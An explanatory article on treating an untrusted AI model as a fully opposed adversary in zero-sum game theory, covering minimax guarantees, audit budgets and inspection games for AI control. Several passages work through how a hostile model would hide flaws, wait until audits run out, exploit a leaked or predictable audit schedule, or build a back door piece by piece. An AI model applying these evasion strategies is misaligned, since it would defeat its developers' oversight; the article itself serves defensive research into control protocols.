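# Modelling an untrusted AI as a fully opposed player in a zero-sum game

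## What does it mean to treat an AI system as a fully opposed player?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Some AI oversight researchers use it to describe a developer that wants useful work from a model it does not trust. For example, the model might write software faster than the developer's staff, but the developer cannot rule out that the model would deliberately act against it, perhaps by hiding a security flaw in the code. These researchers call a capable model that might do this an *untrusted model*.

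The developer has two limited means of checking the untrusted model. One is a *trusted monitor*, a weaker system or a person that reads the model's output and that the developer assumes is not working against them. The other is an *audit budget*, the limited number of outputs or working periods that the developer can inspect closely. The monitor may miss what a more capable system has hidden, and the budget usually covers only a small part of the output. The developer therefore needs a *protocol*, a rule for what to check, when to check it and what to do about a suspicion.

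Research on AI control studies how to use untrusted models safely even if they are working against their developers. It treats the choice of a protocol as a game between developer and model. Some of this research also assumes that the model gains from any loss to the developer, which makes it a *fully opposed adversary*.

### A game with two batches of code

In the children's game of matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret. One of them wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Oversight can produce the same game. Suppose that the model delivers two batches of code, A and B, and hides a flaw in one of them, while the developer can afford to audit only one. (To keep the example small, the model has no option of honest work.) The developer's payoff comes first in each square:

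| | Flaw in A | Flaw in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer audits A** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Developer audits B** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The *players* are the developer and the model. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan, which here is the choice of a batch. A *payoff* is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. Payoffs are set so that the player prefers a higher expected value, which is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A model's payoffs describe what it would choose, whether or not it has wishes or feelings. The game is *zero-sum* because in every square one player's payoff is the negative of the other's.

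A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the developer will definitely audit A, the model's best response is to put the flaw in B. But then the developer does better to audit B, which makes A the better hiding place, and the cycle repeats. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium in this game.

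The solution is a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If the developer tosses a fair coin to pick which batch to audit, the model's expected payoff is 0 wherever it puts the flaw. If the model also chooses by a fair coin, the developer's expected payoff is 0 whichever batch it audits. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two coin tosses form an equilibrium. According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, John Nash proved that every game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, given certain restrictions on the strategies and payoffs. In such an equilibrium, each player's probabilities give the other player the same expected payoff from every choice that the other player randomises over.

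An equilibrium is only a good prediction if the players know enough about each other. The same article lists the standard assumptions that the structure of the game is common knowledge and that the players are rational. The developer's coin toss needs neither assumption to secure an expected payoff of 0, whether the model is brilliant, confused or always picks A. Any other mix has an expected payoff below 0 against some choice by the model. The expected payoff that a strategy secures whatever the opponent does is its *guarantee*, and a strategy with the highest possible guarantee is a *maximin strategy*.

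A developer often has to settle its protocol before the model acts, and the model may find out what the protocol is. Game theorists call this *commitment*, or a Stackelberg game, when one player fixes and announces its strategy before the other chooses. Here the developer would announce that it will toss a coin, but not how the coin will land. Announcing this does not make the developer worse off. More generally, the statistician Abraham Wald observed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) that when both players of a finite zero-sum game use their worst-case strategies, neither can improve its position by discovering the other's strategy.

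### Why the sum means little

A payoff records how a player ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes, so adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes none of the player's choices. What the payoffs add up to is therefore not the important thing, despite the name "zero-sum". For example, if the model's wins in the table are changed to 10 and its losses to 4, the payoffs in each square add up to 9 or 5, but every best response stays the same and the fair coins are still the equilibrium.

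A fixed supply of a resource also doesn't make a game zero-sum. A developer and a model might compete for the same computing time, so that every hour one uses is lost to the other. But if both would prefer any division of the hours to a crash that destroys the machines, their interests still overlap.

What survives the rescaling is the opposition of preferences. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, call a game adversarial if one player ranks any two results in exactly the reverse order from the other. Take such a game, with mixed strategies among the available choices, and write *D* for the developer's payoff and *M* for the model's. Their theorem is that the game is adversarial if and only if

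*M* = −*a* × *D* + *b*, for some positive number *a* and some number *b*.

So a change of scale turns every such game into a zero-sum one. The proof is short given an older result by Fishburn and Roberts, which shows that two representations of the same ranking of the same mixed results can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. If the game is adversarial, −*D* and *M* are two such representations. Game theorists relied on the zero-sum claim long before anyone proved it. Khan and colleagues trace it to a 1957 textbook, and the earliest proof they discuss dates from 2009.

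The condition about mixed results makes full opposition much more demanding than it sounds. In a game with three outcomes, no harm, a small data leak and a disaster, the developer's payoffs might be 0, −1 and −100, and the model's 0, 5 and 6. The two players rank these outcomes in exactly opposite orders. But given a choice between the leak for certain and an even chance of no harm or disaster, both prefer the leak. The developer gets −1 instead of an expected −50, and the model gets 5 instead of an expected 3. The players are therefore not fully opposed.

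Philosophers and economists call this the difference between ordinal and cardinal utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters, and cardinal if the numbers also capture how strong the preferences are. One measures that strength by seeing which gambles the agent would take and on what terms. Full opposition is defined in cardinal terms, so the model must reverse the developer's trade-offs as well as its rankings, and must always favour the gamble the developer would least like it to take. A model that wants to do harm but is content with a modest, safe success does not meet the definition.

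### Between pure conflict and common interest

Full opposition is one end of a scale. At the other end, the two players have identical payoffs, up to rescaling, so whatever helps one helps the other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for AI systems that cooperate, describes the same scale, with pure common interest at one end, pure conflict at the other and "mixed motives" in the broad middle. It places a person and an aligned AI assistant at the common-interest end. Thomas Schelling introduced the term "mixed-motive" to describe "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict" between two players (quoted in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, 2020). Any two-player game can be split into a shared part and an opposed part.

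Pure conflict appears to be rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites a catalogue of the simplest two-player games, where each side has two options and only the ranking of outcomes matters. The overwhelming majority of its 144 distinct games leave the players some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always gives at least two of the three a reason to cooperate, though the usual picture of AI oversight avoids this complication by counting the trusted monitor on the developer's side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar judgement that in the vast majority of real-world strategic interactions, the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed.

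The tally of 144 games is some evidence against modelling an untrusted model as fully opposed, but it counts every arrangement of preferences equally, and a developer faces only the one that training has produced. A more direct reason to expect mixed motives is that many imaginable untrusted models would be *deterrable adversaries*, which gain from an undetected violation but would rather behave than face detection. If the developer also prefers honest work to a foiled attack and the investigation that follows, the two sides agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes, and the game is not one of pure conflict.

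Pure conflict is rare, so researchers may also be assuming it because it is convenient. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives some grounds for this suspicion. In its citation analysis, around 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent references in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 to 4 percent in papers from economics and other multi-agent research. The paper suggests that the attraction may be that a computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game efficiently and the solution comes with a worst-case guarantee. A convenient assumption can still be appropriate, since a developer may want exactly that guarantee.

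### Is opposed, might be opposed, plan as if opposed

Discussions of untrusted models often conflate three claims that need very different support: that the model is fully opposed to its developer, that it might be, and that it is prudent to plan as if it were.

It is a strong factual claim to say that a particular model is fully opposed, because the theorem requires the model's trade-offs to mirror the developer's throughout. The much weaker claim that a model might be fully opposed comes close to the definition of an untrusted model, although a system could also act against its developer on purpose for some narrow end without caring about the developer's other losses.

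The distinction affects how one can reason about odds. *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, separates several reasons for assuming the worst. Training might produce a hostile model simply because many of the models it could produce are hostile. Nothing in that process aims for a bad result, so if half of the possible models were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. This reasoning fails once a hostile model is choosing its own actions. If the model is searching for devastating actions, the fact that they are only a tiny share of the possible actions does not make it unlikely to take one.

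The dispute over full opposition is mostly about whether it is prudent to plan as though a model were fully opposed, which one can accept without believing that any model is. Wald's book contains an early version of this idea. A statistician has to choose a procedure without knowing the true state of the world, and Wald treated this as a zero-sum game against Nature. He granted that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximize the statistician's risk, but he thought it defensible to plan as though it did, since the experimenter cannot know Nature's choice. The case for treating an untrusted model this way looks stronger because a model, unlike Nature, may well learn the protocol and adapt to it.

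Cryptographers reason similarly, as *worst case thinking in ai alignment* points out. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that works against an eavesdropper also works without one. Some replies to the post object to applying this reasoning to AI. One argues that people need an acceptable solution, and that the best solution for the worst case will in most cases be unacceptably bad. Another expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible. Both doubt that a safeguard can handle the worst case without unacceptable drawbacks, though neither denies that such a safeguard would also work in milder cases.

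Assuming full opposition can change both the developer's audit plan and its payoff, as the two batches of code show. Suppose catching a flaw in A is now worth 7 to the developer, because it would also expose older sabotage, and the developer's other payoffs stay the same. A fully opposed model would lose 7 if caught there. A narrower model, which cares only about whether its present flaw gets through, would still lose 1. The developer announces its audit probabilities in advance. If it plans for full opposition, it audits A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent, and its expected payoff is 0.6 wherever the flaw is. If it plans for the narrower model, it audits A 49 percent of the time and B 51 percent. The narrower model then hides the flaw in A, where it is slightly less likely to be caught, and the developer's expected payoff is 2.92. But a fully opposed model would hide the flaw in B,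 which would reduce the developer's expected payoff to 0.02.

The rule built for the narrower model has the higher expected payoff of the two when the developer is more than 20 percent sure that it faces such a model. If a missed flaw in B meant a loss of 100 instead of 1, and the cautious rule were recalculated to match, that threshold would rise to about 93 percent. A developer with no defensible figure for the probability cannot make this comparison. Wald thought the worst-case solution was generally reasonable for problems where the prior probabilities are unknown or do not exist.

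## What does the assumption guarantee, and on what conditions?

A developer that plans for a fully opposed model gets a cap on its expected loss, and the same cap holds for every other kind of model. Suppose that an untrusted model works on two tasks, A and B, and that the developer can audit only one of them. An audit finds any violation on the task it covers. An unaudited violation costs the developer 4 on task A and 1 on task B, while a caught one costs nothing. The model can commit at most one violation. The developer's losses are then:

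| | Violation on A | Violation on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer audits A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Developer audits B** | 4 | 0 |

The developer can lose 1 on B if it always audits A, and 4 on A if it always audits B. It does better by randomising. If it audits A with probability *p*, its expected loss is 4 × (1 − *p*) from a violation on A and *p* from a violation on B. Both are 0.8 when *p* = 0.8. A lower *p* raises the expected loss from a violation on A, and a higher *p* raises the expected loss from a violation on B. So 0.8 is the lowest cap the developer can guarantee on its expected loss, and its maximin strategy is to audit A 80 percent of the time.

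The developer can rely on this cap without knowing anything about the model's motives. The developer's expected loss is 0.8 whether the model always violates on A, always violates on B, or chooses between them by tossing a coin. If the model is honest nine times out of ten, the expected loss is 0.08.

Another plan may still work better against the developer's particular model. If the model would only ever violate on B, auditing B every time would cut the loss to 0, so the cautious developer loses 0.8 because it doesn't know this. But a developer that audits only B because it guessed the model's motive wrong can lose 4.

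### Why the model's payoffs drop out

The general proof is short. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the developer's expected payoff when the developer uses strategy *x* and the model uses strategy *y*. Each *x* has a worst result, which is the lowest value of *u*(*x*, *y*) over everything the model could do. Let *x*\* be the maximin strategy, and call its worst result *v*. Now let the model do anything at all, and call it *y*. The developer's payoff cannot be lower than the lowest payoff that *x*\* can produce, so

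*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ min over all *y*′ of *u*(*x*\*, *y*′) = *v*.

This argument does not use the model's payoffs, so the guarantee holds whether *y* comes from a hostile model, an honest one or one that makes random mistakes. It also holds if the developer is unsure which of several models it has, because an average of numbers that are all at least *v* is also at least *v*.

This makes a cautious protocol easy to reuse. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a similar point about software in a 2014 essay. If a component works only when its inputs follow a certain probability distribution, nobody can tell from a single input whether that condition holds, and other components that use it tend to inherit the condition. A component designed for the worst case works on any input. Similarly, a developer that fits its audits to one model's supposed motives must reconsider those audits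 when it replaces the model. The cautious protocol's cap of 0.8 still holds for the new model as long as the tasks, losses and available violations stay the same.

### What von Neumann's theorem adds

None of this requires a deep theorem. What the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 is that a developer cannot expect to do better than *v* against a fully opposed model that plays well. His minimax theorem covers zero-sum games in which two players each have a finite number of choices and can randomise over them. It states that

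max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is the highest payoff the developer can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff the model can hold it to. The left side cannot exceed the right, because if both players use the strategies that achieve these values, the developer's payoff is at least the left side and at most the right. The hard part is proving that the two sides are equal. Von Neumann later said that he could see no theory of games without this theorem. *A history of the minimax theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2000) traces his conception of it through different mathematical contexts.

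In the two-task game, the model can force the developer's expected loss up to the ceiling by violating on A 20 percent of the time and on B 80 percent. If the developer audits A, it loses 1 with probability 0.8. If it audits B, it loses 4 with probability 0.2. The expected loss is 0.8 either way, which is the ceiling the developer can guarantee itself. A fully opposed model would attack B, the less valuable task, most of the time because the developer guards A more heavily.

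The theorem also implies that it makes no difference in a zero-sum game whether one player commits first, the other does, or they choose at the same time, as Shah points out in *CSC304 Lecture 7*, a set of university course slides. The order can matter in games that are not zero-sum. In Shah's example of such a game, the first player gets 1 in the only Nash equilibrium, 2 by committing to a definite choice, and about 2.5 by committing to a mixed one. A developer that assumes full opposition therefore assumes that announcing its plan has no benefit.

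The theorem can fail when the players have infinitely many choices. Suppose two players each write down a whole number, and the larger number wins 1 from the other player. However the developer randomises, the model can choose a number so large that the developer almost certainly loses. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the developer's floor is −1 and its ceiling is +1. Oversight does not strictly have this problem, because there are only finitely many programs of a limited length. But there are too many for a developer to consider one by one, which threatens the guarantee in another way.

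### What the developer has to get right

The developer doesn't need to know the model's payoffs for the guarantee to hold, but it does need to be right about its own. Suppose the developer loses 10, not 4, from an unaudited violation on A. Auditing A 80 percent of the time then leaves an expected loss of 2 there. With the right figure, the developer would have audited A about 91 percent of the time and capped its expected loss at about 0.91. The developer could also be wrong about the damage from a caught violation. If the figure of 4 is right but a violation on A does damage worth 1 before the audit finds it, the expected loss on A doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

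The cap also limits only the average loss. If the model violates on A, the developer has an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 4. A developer that could survive a loss of 1 but not a loss of 4 should have assigned task A a much larger loss, because payoffs are supposed to reflect which gambles the developer would accept.

The developer also has to list everything the model could do. Suppose the developer forgets a third task, C, where an unaudited violation costs 3. It then never audits C, so a model that violates there costs it 3 every time, nearly four times the supposed cap of 0.8. Even if it had remembered C, the lowest cap it could have guaranteed was 1.71, by auditing A 57 percent of the time, C 43 percent and B never.

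The overlooked option can also be a combination of tasks already in the game. Suppose the model can violate on A and B at once, and catching one violation does nothing to repair the other. The original plan then has an expected loss of 1.6, double what it was without this option. The best plan is now to audit A every time instead of randomising, which caps the expected loss at 1.

This condition is probably the hardest to meet. The more capable the model is compared with its developer, the more likely it is to find an option the developer has missed, and the proof doesn't protect against that. A developer can ask a red team (people or systems that attack a protocol in a test) to look for gaps, but the test covers only the attacks the team tries.

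Finally, the random draw has to stay secret until it is too late for the model to use it. The model may know that the developer audits A 80 percent of the time, but if it also knows which task the developer will audit today, it can always violate on the other one, and the expected loss rises to 1.6. The draw could leak if the developer stores the audit schedule where the model can read it or uses a predictable random number generator. A fixed quota is also risky, because if the developer audits A exactly eight times in every ten periods, a model that has counted eight such audits knows that the rest will fall on B. A simple precaution is to make the draw only after the model has handed in its work, provided that any harm can still be stopped then.

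The opponent must be unable to predict the draw. A developer that was sure of the probability of each violation would not need a random draw. If it knew that the model violated on A 30 percent of the time and on B 70 percent, its expected loss would be 0.7 from auditing A and 1.2 from auditing B, so no mixture could beat always auditing A. Steinhardt accepts this reasoning but thinks randomising is useful even against opponents far less capable than a superintelligence. A person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing on average by choosing at random, and this is worthwhile even if the opponent is only a somewhat better guesser.

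### Opposed about harm, not about everything

These calculations leave out the value of the model's honest work. If they included it, a model opposed to the developer on everything would do no useful work. Suppose good work on both tasks is worth 6 in total and running the model costs 0.5. The developer gets −0.5 if the model is idle, but an average of 4.7 under the 80 percent plan if the model does the work and commits one violation. The developer's maximin strategy is not to run the model, which gives 0, and no audit plan can guarantee more.

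Assuming total opposition doesn't help in choosing between protocols, because it leads to the same advice whatever the protocols are. Researchers usually assume that the model opposes them only over harm. They treat the damage from violations as the payoff in a zero-sum game, and separately measure the value of the model's work when it behaves honestly.

This split is defensible. A developer can see that an idle model is useless and stop paying for it. The more worrying model works well enough to stay in use while it waits for a chance to do damage. Such a model shares the developer's interest in the work going well most of the time, so the whole relationship is not zero-sum even if the contest over harm is.

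But the split also narrows the guarantee, because a cap of 0.8 on expected harm can hold even if the developer gets no useful work. Harm can also be hard to separate from bad work. A slow program wastes some of the developer's money, but if the developer relies on the model to test another system for dangerous faults, deliberately careless testing might do as much damage as a hidden flaw. The developer then has to list careless work among the possible violations and assign it a harm value.

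### Reasons for assuming the worst

A guarantee can be valid and still not justify what the developer gives up for it, so the developer needs some reason to care about the worst case in particular. In his 2021 post *worst case thinking in ai alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris set out several such reasons because he thought that people often confused them.

A zero-sum game fits best when something is optimising against the developer. In Shlegeris's example, ten smart people look for hidden problems in the actions that a misaligned AI proposes, and the AI probably finds a harmful action that they miss. Blocking only some of the AI's harmful options then achieves little. Suppose that the developer can now audit both A and B every time but has still forgotten task C. If an accidental fault is equally likely to affect any of the three tasks, the audits cut the average loss from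 2.67 to 1, but if a model seeks out the task where it can do the most damage, they cut the loss only from 4 to 3.

One reply to the post argues that the optimiser need not be hostile. Users rarely want to break a program, but they pursue their own aims, and optimisation tends to end up at extreme cases. A model with a narrow goal might likewise find a gap in a protocol without caring whether the developer is harmed. This argument extends the case for caution to many models that are not fully opposed, but it gives no reason to expect such a model to pick the most harmful gap.

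A very different reason to assume the worst is to try to solve a problem in full generality, as cryptographers do. For example, in some work on training methods, Shlegeris and his colleagues assumed that they would have no tools for interpreting what happens inside a model. They did this because they wanted an alternative to relying on such tools, not because they expected to lack them.

The two reasons call for different answers to someone who finds a scenario far-fetched. If the worry is a capable opponent, the critic has to argue that there is no such opponent, or that the harmful actions do not exist or are too hard to find. A researcher who wants a general solution can instead agree that the scenario is unlikely and keep working on it until someone shows that the problem is impossible to solve. The researcher can then choose a weaker assumption and lose only some generality. A developer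 with a real opponent cannot solve the problem by weakening the assumption, because the opponent stays the same.

The post's other reasons have less to do with opponents:

- A selection process may produce something bad simply because most of what it could select is bad.
- Many unlikely failures can add up to a likely one. Shlegeris calls the effort to stamp them out "Murphyjitsu". If there are 100 independent ways to fail and each has a probability of 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.
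- Research effort may do the most good where success and failure are about equally likely, so people who expect things to go well should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. Steinhardt replied that this does not pick out even odds in particular, since a less crowded problem might be a better use of time.
- People tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

These are reasons to study bad scenarios or to consider more things that could go wrong. They do not imply that a model will choose whatever is worst for its developer, so they cannot by themselves justify a zero-sum audit plan. Mary Phuong, whom the post thanks, suggested a similar distinction between expecting things to go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do.

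Another commenter defended the habits of computer security specialists but rejected the idea that they must assume the worst. In the commenter's view, they should assign realistic probabilities, remember that an intelligent agent may turn up and make an unlikely event likely, and then allow for cases they have failed to think of. The law article *Maximin* argues that regulators who plan for the worst case will generally reduce well-being, but that doing so is attractive under certain conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. An opponent looking for the worst case could make it probable.

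### When the worst case has no acceptable solution

Steinhardt raised the most persistent objection in the comments. He wrote that machine learning problems are usually impossible to solve under worst-case assumptions because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, this theorem shows that no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that assumes nothing about the world cannot guarantee good predictions.

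Steinhardt gave the example of *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), which he wrote with Percy Liang. They wanted to estimate how large a predictive model's errors would be on new data without having the correct answers. This is impossible without some assumptions, because the correct answers could then be anything. They assumed only that certain parts of the data were statistically independent of each other once the answer was known, and allowed for the worst case everywhere else. Steinhardt said in his comment that even these assumptions were not really reasonable and that the method was far too brittle in practice.

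This is less of a problem for full opposition than it might appear. Steinhardt thought it fine to assume the worst about one facet of a situation, and the audit game does so only for the model's motive, which can be anything. It takes the developer's losses, the list of violations and the secrecy of the draw as given. If the developer assumed the worst about those too, its only guarantee would come from not using the model. The experience with the 2016 method is a warning about these remaining assumptions, because a guarantee that rests on only a few assumptions still fails if one is wrong.

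The researcher David Dalrymple drew nearly the opposite lesson from the no free lunch theorem. He thought that worst-case problems were too easy, because in the worst case no method can beat a brute-force search through all the possibilities. In his view, making progress requires asking about average cases, which is harder. Another commenter agreed that accurate predictions are impossible in the worst case, but thought it was still sensible to aim to do nearly as well as the best rule in hindsight. This commenter hoped that getting a robot not to deliberately murder its owner might be a similarly sensible goal, though it was not yet clear whether it was feasible.

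These replies partly address different questions, because finding the best worst-case plan is different from finding an acceptable one. According to a further reply, the best plan is usually easier to find for the worst case than for the average case, but an acceptable plan is necessarily harder to find. In the two-task game, one line of algebra gives the best plan, but it doesn't determine whether an expected loss of 0.8 is acceptable.

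Steinhardt also disagreed more broadly about which assumptions deserve researchers' time. He was more optimistic about assumptions grounded in experiments, many of which he expected to keep holding as AI systems became more capable. He did not oppose worst-case work in general, and had written his doctoral thesis on robust learning. One of his examples was a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to make language models reliable under attack. He expected that the techniques then available could not make a model fully robust, or even let it withstand a fairly restricted attacker while staying accurate. He was still excited about the project because he thought people would learn from trying.

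Finding that no audit plan is good enough can also show a developer that it must change something else. Shlegeris noted that cryptographers who find no safe method learn that they must keep the eavesdropper out in some other way. Likewise, a developer that can tolerate an expected loss of at most 0.5 has no acceptable plan with two tasks and one audit. It could pay for a second audit, or it could keep the model off task A and audit B every time, which reduces the expected loss to 0 but gives up the value of the model's work on A.

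## How should a limited audit budget be spread against a fully opposed adversary?

So far the developer has made a single choice about where to audit. The problem is harder when a model works for weeks, because every audit leaves one fewer for later and the model can track how many remain. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed this problem for RAND, a US research institute. An arms treaty might let an inspector examine a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or a fixed number of seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests. The inspector must choose which ones to examine, while the other side looks for a chance to cheat undetected. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later uses of this approach in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

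### Ten periods and two audits

In Dresher's game, an *inspector* has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods, and an *inspectee* breaks the rules in at most one period. Here the developer is the inspector and the model is the inspectee. The model sees each audit when it happens, so it always knows how many remain. An audit always finds a violation committed in the same period, and the game then ends. The developer loses 1 if a violation goes undetected, and loses nothing if the model works honestly or is caught.

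Write *v*(*n*, *m*) for the developer's expected payoff when *n* periods and *m* audits remain and both sides play as well as they can. In the current period the developer's payoffs are:

| | Model works honestly | Model violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer audits now** | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | 0 |
| **Developer does not audit now** | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

If the model works honestly, the game continues with one fewer period, and with one fewer audit if the developer just used one. The value of a long game therefore depends on the values of shorter ones. This recursion ends with a value of 0 when there are at least as many audits as periods left, because the developer can audit every time. It ends with a value of −1 when there are no audits left, because the model can violate safely.

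The developer can therefore work backwards. With two periods and one audit left, it audits now with probability *p*. If the model works honestly now, the developer's expected payoff is −*p*, because using the audit now lets the model violate safely in the last period. If the model violates now, the expected payoff is −(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 1/2, which gives a value of −1/2. With three periods and one audit, the same calculation gives *p* = 1/3 and a value of −2/3.

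In each period, the developer should audit with a probability equal to the number of audits left divided by the number of periods left. With ten periods and two audits, that probability is 0.2 in the first period. In the second, it is 1/9 if the developer has just used an audit and 2/9 if it has not. This is equivalent to choosing two of the ten periods at random in advance and keeping the choice secret. The violation succeeds with probability 0.8.

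Counting the audits does not help the model against this rule. If it waits until it has seen both, it can violate safely in any period that remains. But 20 percent of the time the second audit falls in the tenth period and no periods remain, so the model still succeeds with probability 0.8.

The developer does worse with the simpler rule of auditing each period with a fixed probability of 20 percent until it has used both audits. It then has a good chance of having no audits left by the tenth period, and a model that waits until then succeeds about 91 percent of the time.

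Even the best audit rule gives weak protection against a single decisive act, because the adversary's chance of success falls only in proportion to the budget. Auditing four periods in ten lowers that chance to 60 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent requires auditing 95 percent of the periods.

### Von Stengel's general solution

Dresher solved the game for a single violation and for a model that violates as often as it can. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) covers the cases in between. The model may plan up to *k* violations, at most one per period, and keeps the gains from earlier ones even if the developer catches it later. Successive violations can do different amounts of damage. In one of the paper's examples, a series of thefts of nuclear material, the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb.

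The table for the current period becomes:

| | Model works honestly | Model violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer audits now** | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1, *k*) | *b* × *r* |
| **Developer does not audit now** | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k*) | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*, *k* − 1) − *r* |

Here *r* is the damage the next violation does if it succeeds, and *b* is the developer's gain from catching a violation, as a multiple of that damage. Because the game is zero-sum, this gain is also the model's penalty. If *b* = 0, catching the model merely ends the game. If *b* = 1, the developer gains as much from catching a violation as it would have lost from missing it, perhaps because it now has proof that the model is hostile.

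Von Stengel's Theorem 1 gives the value of the game and the probability of auditing in the current period, as long as some audits remain but fewer than the number of periods:

*v*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = −*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

probability of auditing now = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

The two functions are

*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = *r*₁ × C(*n* − 1, *m*) + *r*₂ × C(*n* − 2, *m*) + … + *r*ₖ × C(*n* − *k*, *m*)

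*s*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n*, 0) × *b*ᵐ + C(*n*, 1) × *b*ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(*n*, *m*) × *b*⁰

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, *b*⁰ always counts as 1, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the damage from the first successful violation, the second and so on. (Von Stengel numbers them in the opposite order.) So *t* depends on how much damage the model can do, while *s* depends only on the audits, the periods and the penalty. The proof works up from short games to long ones. It relies on the fact that *s* and *t* both grow like Pascal's triangle, in which each entry is the sum of two entries in the row above.

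For ten periods, two audits and one violation worth 1, *t* is C(9, 2) = 36 and *s* is *b*² + 10*b* + 45. With *b* = 0, the value is −36/45 = −0.8 and the probability of auditing in the first period is 9/45 = 0.2, as before. With *b* = 1, the value improves to −36/56, or about −0.64, and the probability of auditing in the first period falls to 10/56, or about 0.18. As a check, if the model violates in the first period, the developer gains 1 with probability 10/56 and loses 1 with probability 46/56, which averages −36/56.

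The developer still uses both audits when *b* = 1, but it tends to use them later. Under von Stengel's rule, it audits each of the first eight periods with probability 0.18, the ninth with probability 0.21 and the tenth with probability 0.36. When the model is penalised for being caught, it has more reason to wait to see whether the audits run out, so the developer more often keeps one for the end.

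In Dresher's game, a larger penalty moves audits to later periods without reducing their number, because the audit budget is fixed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) analyses a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor, in which a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium probability of an audit. The inspection literature calls this effect the "paradox of penalties".

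Von Stengel also allows *b* to be negative, down to −1, for cases where a caught violation still does some damage. But he assumes that the inspectee behaves whenever an audit is certain, whereas a fully opposed model would violate anyway if it could still cause harm. If catching the violation prevents only half the damage, such a model always violates at some point. The developer's best plan is again to audit two periods chosen uniformly at random, which gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

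### What the developer does not need to know

Suppose the model plans three violations, each worth 1, and *b* = 0. Then *t* is 36 + 28 + 21 = 85, so the expected number of successful violations is 85/45, or about 1.89. If the model violates in each of the first three periods until it is caught, the first violation succeeds with probability 36/45, the first two both succeed with probability 28/45, and all three with probability 21/45, so the developer catches the model before it finishes more often than not. Even a model that violates as often as it can averages only 120/45, or about 2.67, successes. Random audits limit a persistent saboteur much better than one that needs to succeed only once, provided that the developer stops the model when it catches it.

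The audit rule stays the same because *k* and the damage figures appear in *t* but not in *s*, so the developer still audits the first period with probability 0.2. Dresher worked out the values of his two games but not the audit probabilities. Von Stengel thinks Dresher would probably have noticed that the probabilities were the same in both games if he had calculated them.

Under von Stengel's rule, a developer can spread its audits without knowing whether the model has already committed an undetected violation or how many flaws it plans to hide. The method of working backwards normally requires both players to know everything that has happened so far, including whether the model violated in a period that the developer did not audit. The developer cannot know this. Instead, it counts the remaining periods and audits, and acts as though a violation were still to come. If the model has already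 finished, the remaining audits make no difference.

The model's best strategy depends on its plans. With *b* = 0 and ten periods, it violates in the first period with probability 1/10 if it plans one violation, but with probability 1/3 if it faces two audits and plans as many violations as possible. The developer's expected loss also depends on those plans, so the developer can know the best audit rule without knowing how much harm to expect.

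Some attacks do damage only when they are complete. Suppose a back door in a program needs three separate pieces of code and is unusable until the third is added. With *b* = 0, the developer should again audit the first period with probability 0.2, and the attack succeeds with probability 21/45, or about 47 percent.

Von Stengel's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the inspector can ignore *k*, the number of violations the inspectee (here, the model) intends. It applies to games in which the inspectee's payoff depends only on how many violations succeed and whether the inspector ever catches it, and in which each further success increases that payoff. In these games, the audit rule is independent of *k* if and only if the penalty for each violation is the same multiple *b* of the damage that violation would have done.

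If the penalty is the same for every violation, the developer has to know which violation comes next to choose the right audit probability. Which one comes next depends on how many the developer has already missed. Suppose that the penalty is always 1, and that two periods and one audit remain. The developer should audit now with probability 1/3 if the next violation would do damage worth 1, and with probability 4/9 if it would do damage worth 4.

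Proportional penalties are not always natural. In the back door example, the early pieces do no damage by themselves, so a proportional penalty would make catching them worth nothing beyond ending the game. But a developer might learn just as much about the model from the first piece as from the last. If the developer values catching each piece equally, the simple rule no longer has von Stengel's guarantee. The rule carries over to his versions of the game with payoffs that are not opposed and with announced inspection probabilities, as long as penalties stay proportional.

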